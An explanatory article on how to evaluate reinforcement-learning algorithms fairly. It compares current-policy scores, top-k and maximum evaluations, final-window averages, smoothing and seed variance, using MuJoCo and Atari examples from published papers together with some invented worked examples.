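# How to evaluate reinforcement-learning algorithms fairly: current-policy scores, averages of the best evaluations, and random seeds

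## What a learning curve is made of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes its task as finding the sequences of actions that bring an agent the most total reward. The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is whatever its actions affect, which in most research is a simulator. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose parameters the learning algorithm keeps adjusting.

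Papers that propose a new algorithm usually support it with a learning curve, a plot of performance against the amount of training. Readers conclude that the algorithm with the higher curve is better. Whether they are right depends on how the points were computed, and two curves that look alike can plot quite different quantities.

### Hopper, a one-legged robot

Many of these curves come from simulated robots in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics simulator. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) names two commonly used collections of MuJoCo tasks, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control suite. Both contain a robot called Hopper, but the implementations differ, so a return from one collection is a poor guide to a return from the other. The numbers below come from Gym or its successor, the open-source library described in *Gymnasium* (2024).

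Hopper is a flat figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and it has to hop forward without falling over. At each step the policy receives eleven numbers, which give the height of the torso and the angles and speeds of the parts, and it answers with three torques, one per hinge. The documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, gives the reward for a step as

reward = 1 for staying upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques).

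An episode is one attempt from start to end. It stops when the torso sinks below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, and otherwise after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. (Most algorithms train on a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less, but the curves normally show the plain one.)

A Hopper that stands still for the whole episode earns about 1,000 points, and the torque penalty can subtract at most 3. A return of 3,500 therefore means roughly 2,500 points of forward motion, an average of 2.5 metres per second, or 20 metres in eight seconds. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists a return of 18.8 for a policy that acts at random and so falls almost at once. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the widely used algorithm TD3 averaged 3,226 after one million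 steps and 3,682 after five million. The paper's own algorithm, TD7, reached 4,075.

Scores for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with six motors, are on a different scale. The reward formulas in *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include an upright bonus for Hopper but none for HalfCheetah, and a HalfCheetah episode does not end when the robot falls. Random actions score about −289 on HalfCheetah, and TD7 scores 18,165 after five million steps.

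### Two families of algorithm

On-policy methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) collect a batch of experience with the current policy, use it to update the policy, and then discard it. Off-policy methods such as DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), its successor TD3, and SAC (soft actor-critic) store their experience in a replay buffer. *Boosting Soft Actor-Critic* (Wang and Ross, 2019) describes how the current policy adds new steps to the buffer, the oldest are dropped once it holds perhaps a million, and the algorithm trains on random samples of the rest. Each step can therefore be used in many updates. Kim and colleagues say that PPO is stable and easy to tune but uses data inefficiently, while off-policy methods need less data but are prone to instability. When learning curves are plotted against environment steps, those of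 off-policy methods tend to rise earlier and less smoothly than those of on-policy methods. In their MuJoCo experiments, Kim and colleagues gave PPO four million steps and every other method one million.

### From episodes to a suite

One episode is a poor measure of a policy. In Hopper, each episode starts from a slightly different position, and an unstable gait may work from one start and fail from the next. Researchers therefore pause training at intervals and run the policy for several test episodes without updating it. The mean return of those episodes is one evaluation. Wang and Ross ran five episodes every 5,000 steps. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, a 2021 paper, used ten every 100,000 steps. Training episodes are a poor substitute because off-policy algorithms normally update after every step, so, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, the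 policy changes during an episode.

Even at this lowest level, taking the mean is a choice. TD7 keeps a checkpoint, a copy of the policy from one point in training, and replaces it when a newer policy does better. It compares policies by their worst result over a handful of episodes, which penalises a policy that hops well but occasionally falls. An author could also report the best episode, which would give a higher score.

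A run consists of all the evaluations from one complete training. Training for a million steps with a test every 5,000 gives 200 evaluations, which authors condense in different ways. *AFU* (2024), which introduces an off-policy algorithm, smooths each run with a moving average over ten evaluations. *CARE-VI* (2026) tabulates returns over the last ten. The MuJoCo table in *ChainerRL* (2019), a paper on a software library, gives the maximum evaluation of each run for DDPG and TD3 but the final one for PPO, TRPO and SAC. The caption discloses this difference, which may follow the published results included in the table for comparison. Comparing TD3 with SAC in this table therefore means comparing maximum evaluations with final ones.

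A random seed is the number that starts a run's random-number generators. Runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different scores, so researchers repeat the training, often ten times, and average the results. Some keep only the best few runs, which is different from picking good evaluations within each run. The result also depends on whether they average the runs before or after finding the peak. Suppose one run scores 1,000, 3,000 and 2,000 at its three evaluations, and another scores 2,000, 1,000 and 3,000. The averaged curve is 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500, so its peak is 2,500, while the average of the two runs' peaks is 3,000. The average of the peaks is never lower than the peak of the average, and "best average score" could describe either. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an Atari paper, defines its "best reward" as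 the highest average reward "from over four trials", so readers have to guess which calculation it means.

Last, authors combine tasks into a suite. Raw returns will not do, since a score like TD7's 18,165 on HalfCheetah would swamp its 4,075 on Hopper. Kim and colleagues rescale each task so that the random policy scores 0 and TD7 after five million steps scores 1:

normalised score = (return − random return) / (TD7 return − random return).

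After normalisation, a return of 2,047 on Hopper and one of 8,938 on HalfCheetah both count as 0.5, so averaging over tasks makes sense. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) similarly aggregates normalised final returns from 757 MuJoCo runs, but warns that tuning and training budgets differed between experiments. Showing only the tasks on which a method does well is also a form of selection, close to taking a maximum over tasks.

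Together, these operations make each point on an *AFU* curve an average of 1,000 episodes, because each evaluation covers ten episodes, the moving average covers ten evaluations, and the final mean covers ten seeds. If one run collapses for a single evaluation and then recovers, the plotted line dips by only a hundredth of the collapse. *AFU* reports all three averages, so a reader can work this out. If a paper omits one of them, the reader may not be able to tell whether a smooth line comes from a steady algorithm or a wide averaging window.

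### Why performance goes down as well as up

Learning in these tasks is non-monotonic, meaning that the policy sometimes gets worse. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this partly to a closed loop in which the policy generates the data that the algorithm uses to change the policy. Once Hopper hops well, it seldom returns to the awkward postures of its early training, and the network may forget what it learned about them. Wang and Ross suspected this kind of forgetting when they shrank SAC's replay buffer from a million steps to 100,000. On Ant and Walker2d, learning was fastest at first with the small buffer, but then it plateaued and larger buffers overtook it.

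Value estimates are another source of trouble. Off-policy methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that will follow an action. Nobody can supply the right answer in advance, so the algorithm builds a target from the reward it has just received and the critic's own prediction for the next step:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, Q the critic's prediction, s′ and a′ the next state and action, and γ a discount factor of at most 1. Researchers call this bootstrapping. An error in the prediction for the next step enters the target for the present one, and repeated updates can pass it on and enlarge it. The agent also explores, that is, it tries actions at random to find better ones, and this adds noise to the data behind every update.

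A single update can ruin a policy. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D’Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies from PPO, TD3 and SAC, applied 1,000 alternative updates to each, and measured the return after every one. For many policies, up to roughly a tenth of the updates cut the return to less than half its usual value. The policies that these updates produced moved much like the successful ones until a sudden misstep. In the walking task, the misstep ended the episode; in HalfCheetah, it left the robot stuck in a position that earned almost nothing. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) did a similar experiment with PPO, varying only the sample of data used for the update. They used versions of the tasks built for another simulator, Brax, and found that returns after one update had a standard deviation of about 234 on Hopper and 799 on Walker2D.

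PPO is thus only relatively stable, and Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how far its policy falls below its earlier best over whole runs. They trained it with 30 seeds per task and tested its successive policies from 500 fixed starting states, enough to keep testing noise small. Their measure of degradation is 0 when the current policy is the best so far and 1 when it has fallen to the average of all policies so far, or lower. The median was 0.02 on a simple lunar-lander game, but 0.23 on Hopper, 0.32 on HalfCheetah and 0.44 on Walker2d. The Hopper figure means that PPO's current policy had typically lost about a quarter of the best policy's lead over the average.

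Few published curves use 500 episodes per point. With five or ten, an evaluation is the policy's true average return plus a sizeable error, so a dip or peak in the curve may come from a change in the policy's performance or from chance in the test episodes.

### Two ways to draw the same run

Call the evaluations of a run so far $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t$. Current-policy evaluation plots the latest:

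$$C_t = x_t$$

Top-k averaging plots the mean of the k highest. If $x_{(1)} \ge x_{(2)} \ge \ldots \ge x_{(t)}$ are the same evaluations sorted from best to worst, then

$$T_t = \frac{x_{(1)} + x_{(2)} + \ldots + x_{(k)}}{k}$$

With k = 1 this is the maximum so far. While a run has fewer than k evaluations, the simplest convention is to average all of them. Here are both protocols on six invented Hopper evaluations, with k = 3:

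| Evaluation | Current policy | Three highest so far | Top-3 average | Maximum (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,500, 300 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,000, 1,500, 300 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 900 | 3,000, 1,500, 900 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 2,700 | 3,000, 2,700, 1,500 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 3,000, 2,700, 2,100 | 2,600 | 3,000 |

From the k-th evaluation onwards, a top-k line cannot fall, because each new evaluation either replaces a lower one or changes nothing. The plot therefore hides every later setback. For example, when the policy's score falls from 3,000 to 900 at the fourth evaluation, the top-3 line rises from 1,600 to 1,800, because 900 replaces 300 in the average. The line can also lag behind improvements. At the third evaluation it stands at 1,600, while the current policy scores 3,000.

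The final 2,600 is the average score of three policies, from the third, fifth and sixth evaluations. Because the highest scores tend to be the lucky ones, this average probably overstates how well those policies perform. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) makes the same objection to the maximum, calling it a biased estimate of an agent's best performance. A moving average would instead use the last three evaluations, whatever their scores, and would end at 1,900.

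A steadier algorithm might have evaluations of 300, 900, 1,500, 1,800, 2,100 and 2,400. Its final current-policy score is higher than this algorithm's (2,400 versus 2,100), but its top-3 average is lower (2,100 versus 2,600).

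## Deciding what the reported number should stand for

Which of those two invented algorithms is better depends on how the winner will be used. If a company will copy the last policy onto its robots, it should choose the steadier algorithm. If it can save a policy at any point in training, the erratic algorithm may be the better choice because of its peak of 3,000, provided that a second test confirms that score. Whoever runs a comparison should decide which use matters before drawing any curves, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the statistic that favours one's own algorithm.

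### Reward during training, or the quality of the policy

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, distinguish two views of reinforcement learning. In the online view, rewards count throughout the learning process, which need not have an end. In the policy-optimisation view, training is only preparation, and what counts is the average return of one fixed policy over complete episodes. For a training run of T steps, the corresponding scores are

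online score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

final-policy score = mean return of the policy held at step T, over new test episodes.

The online score suits a warehouse robot that learns to grip parcels while it fills orders, because a parcel dropped in the first week is as bad as one dropped in the tenth. If a walking controller learns in a simulator before anyone installs it on a robot, its falls during training do no damage, so the final-policy score is the right one to report.

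According to the textbook section *Evaluating RL Algorithms*, the choice depends on whether the agent has time to learn safely before deployment. An agent that must learn on the job may never be able to stop exploring. One way to judge it is to plot cumulative reward, the sum of all rewards so far, against the number of steps. The lowest point of this curve shows how much reward the agent loses before it starts to improve, and the point where the curve climbs back through zero shows when it has made up this loss. The slope at the end shows how good the settled policy is. In Hopper, nearly every step gives a positive reward, so the curve would hardly dip, and one would first subtract the reward a reasonable existing controller earns in the same time.

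Both scores matter in some projects. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) notes that people who model laboratory work commonly ignore failed experiments as long as the final design is good. The researchers running the experiments may still want some successes along the way.

The choice also changes what a good algorithm has to do. Under the online score, an agent must balance trying new actions against using the best one it knows. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that separate tests remove this dilemma, because the agent's behaviour during training doesn't count towards the score. The two kinds of learning curve can look much the same, and the paper advises authors to explain why they chose one or the other.

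*GR2PO* (2026), which introduces a robot-control algorithm, reports both training and test scores for the same runs. On the four-legged Ant task, PPO averaged 5,557 over its last 100 training episodes, but its final policies averaged 6,610 in a separate test. The test used deterministic actions, without the randomness PPO needs for exploration, which probably explains much of the gap. On Walker2d, SAC leads PPO by 4,794 to 4,616 in training, but PPO leads by 5,965 to 5,294 in the test. With five seeds and standard deviations between 434 and 1,015, this reversal could easily be chance, but a reader who saw only one pair of scores would not know about it.

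Switching off exploration doesn't always raise scores either. In Atari games, policies that occasionally act at random tend to outscore policies that never do, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

Software can accidentally blur the distinction. The DDPG code that Henderson and colleagues started from ran only part of a test episode after each stretch of training, so a complete episode spanned several successive policies. They changed the code to run ten full test episodes with one policy.

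### Four measures on Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment lets learning programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games. Sixty learning curves are hard to print and even harder to compare, so researchers usually reduce each curve to a single number. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* examines three ways of doing this and proposes a fourth.

The earliest benchmark papers evaluated agents after training. The blogger yobibyte (2017), in *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain*, quotes one procedure in which each trial had 5,000 training episodes followed by 500 test episodes without learning. This measure rewards only a good final policy. It does not show how quickly the agent learned, and an agent could spend all of training exploring, score badly, and then switch to its best behaviour for the test. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* treats this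 as a defect because its authors expect an agent to keep improving as it gains experience, but it is not a defect when the goal is a policy to deploy.

Evaluation of the best policy became common after the 2015 paper on DQN (deep Q-network), the first algorithm to play a large fraction of these games at a human level. The researchers tested the policy regularly during training and ran the final test on the best one. This measure reflects the highest performance reached during training, which suits a team that would save that policy. It ignores stability, since an algorithm that reaches its peak once scores the same as one that stays there. The second test is needed because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. yobibyte found a paper that skipped this test and reported each game's best window of three million training steps, using the same scores to select the window and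 to report the result.

The area under the learning curve takes all of training into account. With evenly spaced evaluations it amounts to their average,

A = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n) / n,

multiplied by the length of training. It rewards an algorithm for getting good early and staying good for a long time, and a brief spike adds little. However, the average is the same whatever order the evaluations come in. A run that climbs steadily from 0 to 3,000 and a run that falls steadily from 3,000 to 0 have equal areas. The invented Hopper runs show a milder version of the problem: the erratic algorithm averages 1,750 and the steadier one 1,500, although the steadier one ends higher.

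The paper itself proposes averaging the scores from the last k training episodes and reporting this average at several points in training. (In top-k averaging, k is the number of highest evaluations instead.) The paper uses 100 episodes and reports the average after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames of play. An algorithm does well on this measure if it performs well while it learns and has not collapsed by the time of the report. The method needs no separate test phase, and the early reports let a laboratory compare its algorithm at 10 million frames without training for 200 million, which is about 38 days of continuous play.

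This proposal has drawbacks too. The last 100 episodes may come from many slightly different policies, and they include the agent's exploratory mistakes, so the average is not the score of any single policy that could be deployed. The proposal's experiments used a 1 percent rate of random actions for DQN because they had no separate evaluation phase. Reporting scores at only four points in training also leaves long gaps. An algorithm could collapse and recover between 100 and 200 million frames, and the table would not show it.

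### Centipede

In the game Centipede, the measures disagree about as sharply as they can. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* compares DQN with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, an older kind of learner that predicts future reward from a weighted sum of hand-designed features of the screen. These are the average scores over the last 100 training episodes before each mark, with 24 runs for Sarsa and five for DQN:

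| Frames of training | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8,227 | 3,075 |
| 50 million | 12,968 | 2,280 |
| 100 million | 15,600 | 2,555 |
| 200 million | 1,189 | 2,839 |

Sarsa improves up to 100 million frames and then loses more than 90 percent of its score. DQN also has a setback, between 10 and 50 million frames, but it slowly recovers and ends with more than twice Sarsa's score.

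Sarsa has the higher best score, 15,600 to DQN's 3,075, and the larger area under the curve. Joining the scores at the four marks with straight lines gives an average of about 10,400 for Sarsa and 2,600 for DQN. Even if Sarsa collapsed immediately after the 100-million mark, its average would still be about 6,600. DQN wins on the last 100 episodes, 2,839 to 1,189, and would presumably also win in an evaluation after training. Only the series of four reports shows both that Sarsa was far ahead for at least half of training and that training it for the full period would produce a poor policy.

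Centipede is an extreme case. Sarsa scored lower at 200 million frames than at 100 million in only 10 percent of the 60 games, and the drop was statistically significant in three. DQN scored higher at one of the earlier marks than at 200 million frames in about 25 games, but none of its declines between 100 and 200 million frames was significant. With five runs per game, the test may have been too weak to detect them. In most games, the final and best scores would probably differ less than they do in Centipede, but a reader who has only the best score cannot tell which games are the exceptions.

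### What papers have reported

Henderson and colleagues include a table of the metrics reported in earlier work on HalfCheetah and Hopper, with nine entries from six papers. All nine give an average return, often approximate, for at least one of the tasks. Three also give a maximum return, and two others give a standard error. For Hopper, the two entries from a paper on the Q-Prop algorithm give only maxima, 2,604 and 2,486, which cannot properly be compared with the average of about 2,200 listed for PPO. Nine entries are too few to show how common each practice was, but they do show that papers that readers would naturally compare reported different quantities.

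Readers also cannot convert one quantity into the other. When Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on Hopper with one code library, the average return was 2,021 and the maximum was 3,229, which is 60 percent higher. With another library, the average was 2,965 and the maximum was 3,034, only 2 percent higher. The first library therefore had the better maximum but a much worse average. Henderson and colleagues conclude that maximum returns alone are typically inadequate for a fair comparison because so many of these algorithms are unstable. They add that averages can also mislead if the reader does not know how widely the runs varied.

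Recent MuJoCo papers still differ in which number they report. *SAVGO* (2026), which introduces an off-policy algorithm, gives the maximum evaluation over one million steps in its main table and says so in the caption, but a later table gives the return after the full million. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) averages the final five evaluations of each run. *CARE-VI*, as described earlier, averages the last ten. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) averages training returns over the last quarter of training. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, report both the final performance and the area under the curve. On Walker2d, their variant of DDPG beats the original on both measures, with a final score of 320 against 200 and an area about 48 percent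 larger.

Most of these papers report performance late in training, and only one leads with the maximum. They are a few examples, not a survey, but they show that copying baseline scores from one paper into another is risky. Two of them report results for PPO trained on version 5 of the tasks for one million steps with ten seeds. On Hopper, *SAVGO* reports a maximum of 3,527, while the paper that averages the final five evaluations reports 2,398. On HalfCheetah, the maximum is lower than the late average, at 2,363 compared with 4,068. The choice of statistic alone cannot explain that result, so differences in code or settings must also matter, and readers cannot separate the two effects using the published numbers.

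### Matching the statistic to the question

Sample efficiency is how much an algorithm learns from a given amount of experience. The area under the curve is one measure of it, if the horizontal axis counts steps. Counting episodes would favor successful policies in a task like Hopper, where they get more steps of experience from each episode. Another measure is the time an algorithm takes to reach a fixed score. *CARE-VI* records when each method first reaches 95 percent of the unmodified algorithm's score. Its own method has the highest mean return in all twelve comparisons but reaches this threshold first in only seven, so a method that ends higher has not necessarily learned faster. The first crossing can also be a lucky evaluation, and it doesn't show how the algorithm performed afterward.

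*Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a useful measure of stability. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recorded data, and practitioners often have no reliable way to test a policy before using it, so they have to stop training at a more or less arbitrary point. To imitate this, the paper pools the last 10 percent of evaluations from each of five runs and reports the tenth percentile, the score that nine out of ten of these evaluations exceed. Frequent late dips lower this score, and so does a single failed run, because it supplies a fifth of the pool. Plotting the runs separately shows which has happened.

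All these statistics summarise returns, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. Henderson and colleagues found that a robot in the Swimmer task could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, and its learning curve looked like successful training. They recommend showing videos of the learned policy alongside the scores.

| Question | Statistic to report | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
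| How well does a robot do while it learns on the job? | Total or average reward over all of training, exploration included | A collapse near the end |
| How good is the policy that we will ship? | Mean return of that policy in new test episodes | How long training took and how much went wrong on the way |
| How much experience does the algorithm need? | Area under the curve for a fixed number of steps, or steps needed to reach a score chosen in advance | Whether the policy stays good |
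| How risky is it to stop training at an arbitrary point? | A low percentile of the late evaluations, with the runs also plotted separately | How quickly the algorithm learned, and how good its best policy was |

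## Reporting the current policy

Most of the statistics in that table are computed from the same series of test scores, taken at regular intervals, each for the policy as it stood at the time. Current-policy evaluation plots the whole series unchanged. Because no score is selected for being high, each point is an unbiased estimate of how well one policy performs. Random variation between test episodes also affects the curve, by an amount that depends on the test settings.

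### Running the tests

A schedule that suits most MuJoCo comparisons runs as follows:

1. Before the first run, fix the number of training steps, the interval between tests and the number of episodes per test, and use the same values for every algorithm.
2. Test the untrained policy. After that, pause training at each interval and freeze the policy.
3. Run the test episodes in a second copy of the environment, with exploration switched off, and keep them out of the replay buffer.
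4. Save the return of every episode, not only the mean, together with the number of training steps so far.
5. Resume training exactly where it stopped.
6. At the end, compute the final statistic for each run, either the last evaluation or the mean of the last ten, and then average over runs.

*AFU* runs ten evaluation episodes every 10,000 training steps. *CARE-VI* runs ten every 5,000, the same schedule as *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested every 1,000 steps. The Stable-Baselines3 library defaults to five episodes every 10,000 steps, according to Echevarrieta and colleagues.

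Frequent tests require a lot of extra simulation. Ten full Hopper episodes take 10,000 simulated steps, so testing every 10,000 training steps doubles the simulation, and testing every 1,000 multiplies it by eleven. Each test step takes less computation than a training step, though, because it involves no network updates. Testing a poor policy takes fewer steps in Hopper, where the robot soon falls and the episode ends, but a HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps.

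Five or ten episodes are usually enough to tell a good policy from a bad one. Echevarrieta and colleagues ranked the policies within each PPO run by their mean return over a few episodes, then compared this ranking with one based on 500 other episodes. With five episodes, the rank correlation (1 means the same order) averaged 0.98 on Hopper and 0.90 on HalfCheetah. With 50 episodes, it was above 0.98 on both. Late checkpoints are harder to tell apart, and these correlations probably overstate the reliability of short tests, because each ranking covers all of training, including poor early policies that any test would put last.

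Exploration should normally be off during evaluation. For TD3 and DDPG, this means leaving out the random noise that the algorithm adds to its actions. SAC and PPO policies are themselves random, so evaluators usually take the mean action instead of sampling one. For DQN, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the test policy either always takes the action with the highest predicted value or keeps a small rate of random actions, depending on the benchmark. Authors should state which they did. If the deployed robot will sample its actions, the test should sample them too.

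Using a second copy of the environment keeps tests from affecting training. A test in the training environment would cut an episode short and use up random numbers, so a different test schedule would change what the algorithm learned. Some software also rescales observations using running averages, in which case the test copy must use the training run's averages without updating them during the test.

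Start positions can be the same in every test or new each time. Echevarrieta and colleagues used the same ones for all checkpoints, so differences between scores depended less on luck. Stable-Baselines3 draws new ones by default. A small fixed set may happen to suit one gait, and more tests or runs won't average that advantage away. One compromise is to draw a new set for each test but give both algorithms the same sequence of sets.

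### The error in one point

Suppose an author tests n runs at the same moment in training, each with m episodes. The score of run i is then

$$x_i = \mu + a_i + b_i + e_i$$

where μ is the score that the algorithm would average over endless runs. The term a is the lasting advantage or handicap of this run, b is how far its policy currently stands above or below the run's own recent level, and e is the luck of the test episodes. If the three are independent and each run has its own start positions, the variance of the plotted average is

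$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \sigma^2_{\text{osc}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}}{m}\right)$$

Here σ_ep is the standard deviation of single-episode returns for one fixed policy. Take invented Hopper values of 400 points for the differences between runs, 300 for the oscillation within a run and 500 for single episodes:

| Design | Between runs | Oscillation | Episodes | Total variance | Standard error |
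|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 10 episodes | 32,000 | 18,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 | 235 |
| 5 runs, 100 episodes | 32,000 | 18,000 | 500 | 50,500 | 225 |
| 5 runs, 10 episodes, mean of last ten tests | 32,000 | 1,800 | 500 | 34,300 | 185 |
| 20 runs, 10 episodes | 8,000 | 4,500 | 1,250 | 13,750 | 117 |

Running ten times as many test episodes lowers the standard error by only ten points, because episodes already contributed the least variance. Averaging the last ten tests also removes most of the oscillation. The table assumes that successive tests oscillate independently, but neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the gain is smaller in practice. Only more runs reduce the variance of 32,000 that comes from differences between runs.

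The results of *CARE-VI* suggest how much scores can vary between runs. On Ant, TD7 averaged 7,451 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2,219 between them. Each run's score was already a mean over 100 episodes, from ten tests of ten episodes each, so luck in the test episodes probably doesn't explain such a wide spread.

An author who has saved every episode can estimate all three parts. The spread of returns within a test gives the episode part. The spread of a run's late tests around their own mean, after subtracting the episode part, gives the oscillation. The lasting difference between runs is whatever spread between the runs' means is left after accounting for the other two parts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that a standard deviation across the checkpoints of one run cannot be used to determine how many seeds a comparison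 needs.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured the episode part directly. Two kinds of agent, with 30 runs each, learned to find and pick up a red ball on small grid maps. Every saved policy then played the same maps three more times with its network frozen, so any change in its score had to be evaluation noise. The paper's formula for the variance of a mean score resembles the one above, with separate terms for seeds, maps and repeated plays, each divided by its own count. If both agents play the same maps, the difficulty the maps pose to both cancels in the comparison. The formula has no separate term for oscillation, so for the final score, oscillation must be counted mostly in the seed term.

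The study also shows that some statistics amplify this noise. One was a yes-or-no measure of whether a run had "acquired" the task, meaning it scored above a threshold on two consecutive tests. Evaluation noise made up 76 percent of the variance in that measure. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that detecting a 10-point difference would take about a hundred seeds with this measure but only about ten with the final success rate. The number of steps needed to reach a set score, one of the measures of sample efficiency described earlier, also depends on crossing a threshold and probably has some of the same weakness.

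The share of variance from each source differs between methods, so authors should not borrow these shares from another paper. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) divided the variance of its scores among task, configuration, training seed and test episode. On continuous tasks, differences between tasks accounted for about 75 percent of the variance with one-step methods but 24 to 45 percent with multi-step variants. Among each method's best quarter of configurations, seed and episode noise accounted for larger shares. Noise may therefore matter more in a comparison of well-tuned algorithms than in one that includes poor settings.

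### The last evaluation or the last ten

The last evaluation describes one policy that somebody could deploy, and for that purpose it deserves a longer test than ten episodes. As a summary of the algorithm it is needlessly noisy, which is why many papers average the final stretch:

| Paper | Steps between tests | Tests in the final average | Training they cover | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AFU* | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 steps | 10 |
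| *CARE-VI* | 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 steps | 3 |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 steps | 10 |

The last ten evaluations span 100,000 training steps in *AFU* and 50,000 in *CARE-VI*. Saglam and Kalogerias use the last fifty, which also span 50,000 steps. Within *AFU*, the last ten evaluations cover 10 percent of a one-million-step run on Reacher but only 2 percent of a five-million-step run on HalfCheetah. Authors should therefore report the window in steps as well as in evaluations.

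The mean of the last ten test scores estimates what a user would get by stopping training at a random moment in that window. If an algorithm is still improving, the mean understates its current score. For example, if the score rises by 20 points per test, the mean is 90 points below the current score. This puts the algorithm at a small disadvantage against one that has levelled off.

### Where training stops

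Both versions of the final number depend on when training ends. The two invented Hopper runs from earlier, one erratic and one steadier, show how much:

| Training ends after evaluation | Erratic, current | Steadier, current | Erratic, mean of last three | Steadier, mean of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 4 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 2,700 | 2,100 | 2,200 | 1,800 |
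| 6 | 2,100 | 2,400 | 1,900 | 2,100 |

On the current score, the lead changes from each evaluation to the next. Averaging the last three scores leaves only one change, but it comes between the fifth and sixth evaluations, so the winner still depends on the end point. An author who looks at the curves first can stop wherever the new algorithm is ahead. Saglam and Kalogerias trained each algorithm until its evaluation reward converged, which leaves room for judgement about when a curve is flat. Fixing the number of steps in advance avoids that judgement. With either method, the final number should be reported with the full curve, or at least with scores at several points in training, as in the Atari proposal that exposed the collapse on Centipede.

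Even a fixed end point favours some algorithms. An algorithm that shrinks its updates as the planned end of training approaches will have a stable policy by the final tests, but would score worse if training stopped halfway.

The protocol also gives a lower score to an algorithm that finds a good policy and then drifts away from it, even if the user could have saved that policy. A comparison based only on final scores may reject the algorithm that would have produced the better policy for the robot.

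### Smoothing

Many authors smooth their curves to make them readable. A moving average over w tests plots

$$S_t = \frac{x_t + x_{t-1} + \ldots + x_{t-w+1}}{w}$$

Averaging over a window of w tests shrinks a one-test peak to 1/w of its height and spreads it over w tests. It shrinks collapses in the same way. Suppose a Hopper policy scoring 3,000 drops to 500 for two tests and then recovers. The plotted line falls only to 2,500 with a window of ten. With a window of 50 it falls only to 2,900, and a reader would probably miss the collapse. If the policy never recovers, the ten-test line takes ten tests to reach 500, so a sudden failure near the end of training looks like a gentle decline.

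Averaging over a window of only current and past scores also delays the curve. When scores rise steadily, a window of w tests delays it by (w − 1)/2 tests, or 45,000 steps for ten tests run 10,000 steps apart. A centred window avoids this delay, but it includes later scores, so an improvement appears on the plot before it has happened.

Smoothing also changes the shaded band around the curve. Whether an author smooths before or after averaging over runs affects the spread between runs but not the average line. With the invented values above and ten episodes per test, the standard deviation between runs is 524 points for single tests and 414 for ten-test averages, so the smoothed plot has a narrower band even though the runs are no more alike.

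*Open RL Benchmark* examined a selection of well-known papers and found that many plotted raw curves. Those that smoothed their curves seldom gave enough detail for anyone to repeat the process. Only one described the smoothing precisely, and two others had probably smoothed their curves without mentioning it. A caption needs to give the type of average, its width in training steps, and whether the band comes from raw or smoothed runs. Drawing the individual raw runs faintly behind the average is easy and lets readers see the collapses.

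### Scores from training episodes

Some learning curves plot the returns that the agent earned while collecting its training data, so they require no separate test episodes. The same survey found that curves from separate tests were more common, and that a few older papers did not specify which kind they plotted.

Training scores differ from test scores in two main ways, which can bias them in opposite directions. Exploration usually lowers the return, as it probably did for PPO in *GR2PO*. Training scores are also averages over past episodes, and therefore past policies. Stable-Baselines3 averages the last 100 episodes by default, which on HalfCheetah means the last 100,000 steps. Such an average is too high after a recent collapse and too low during rapid improvement.

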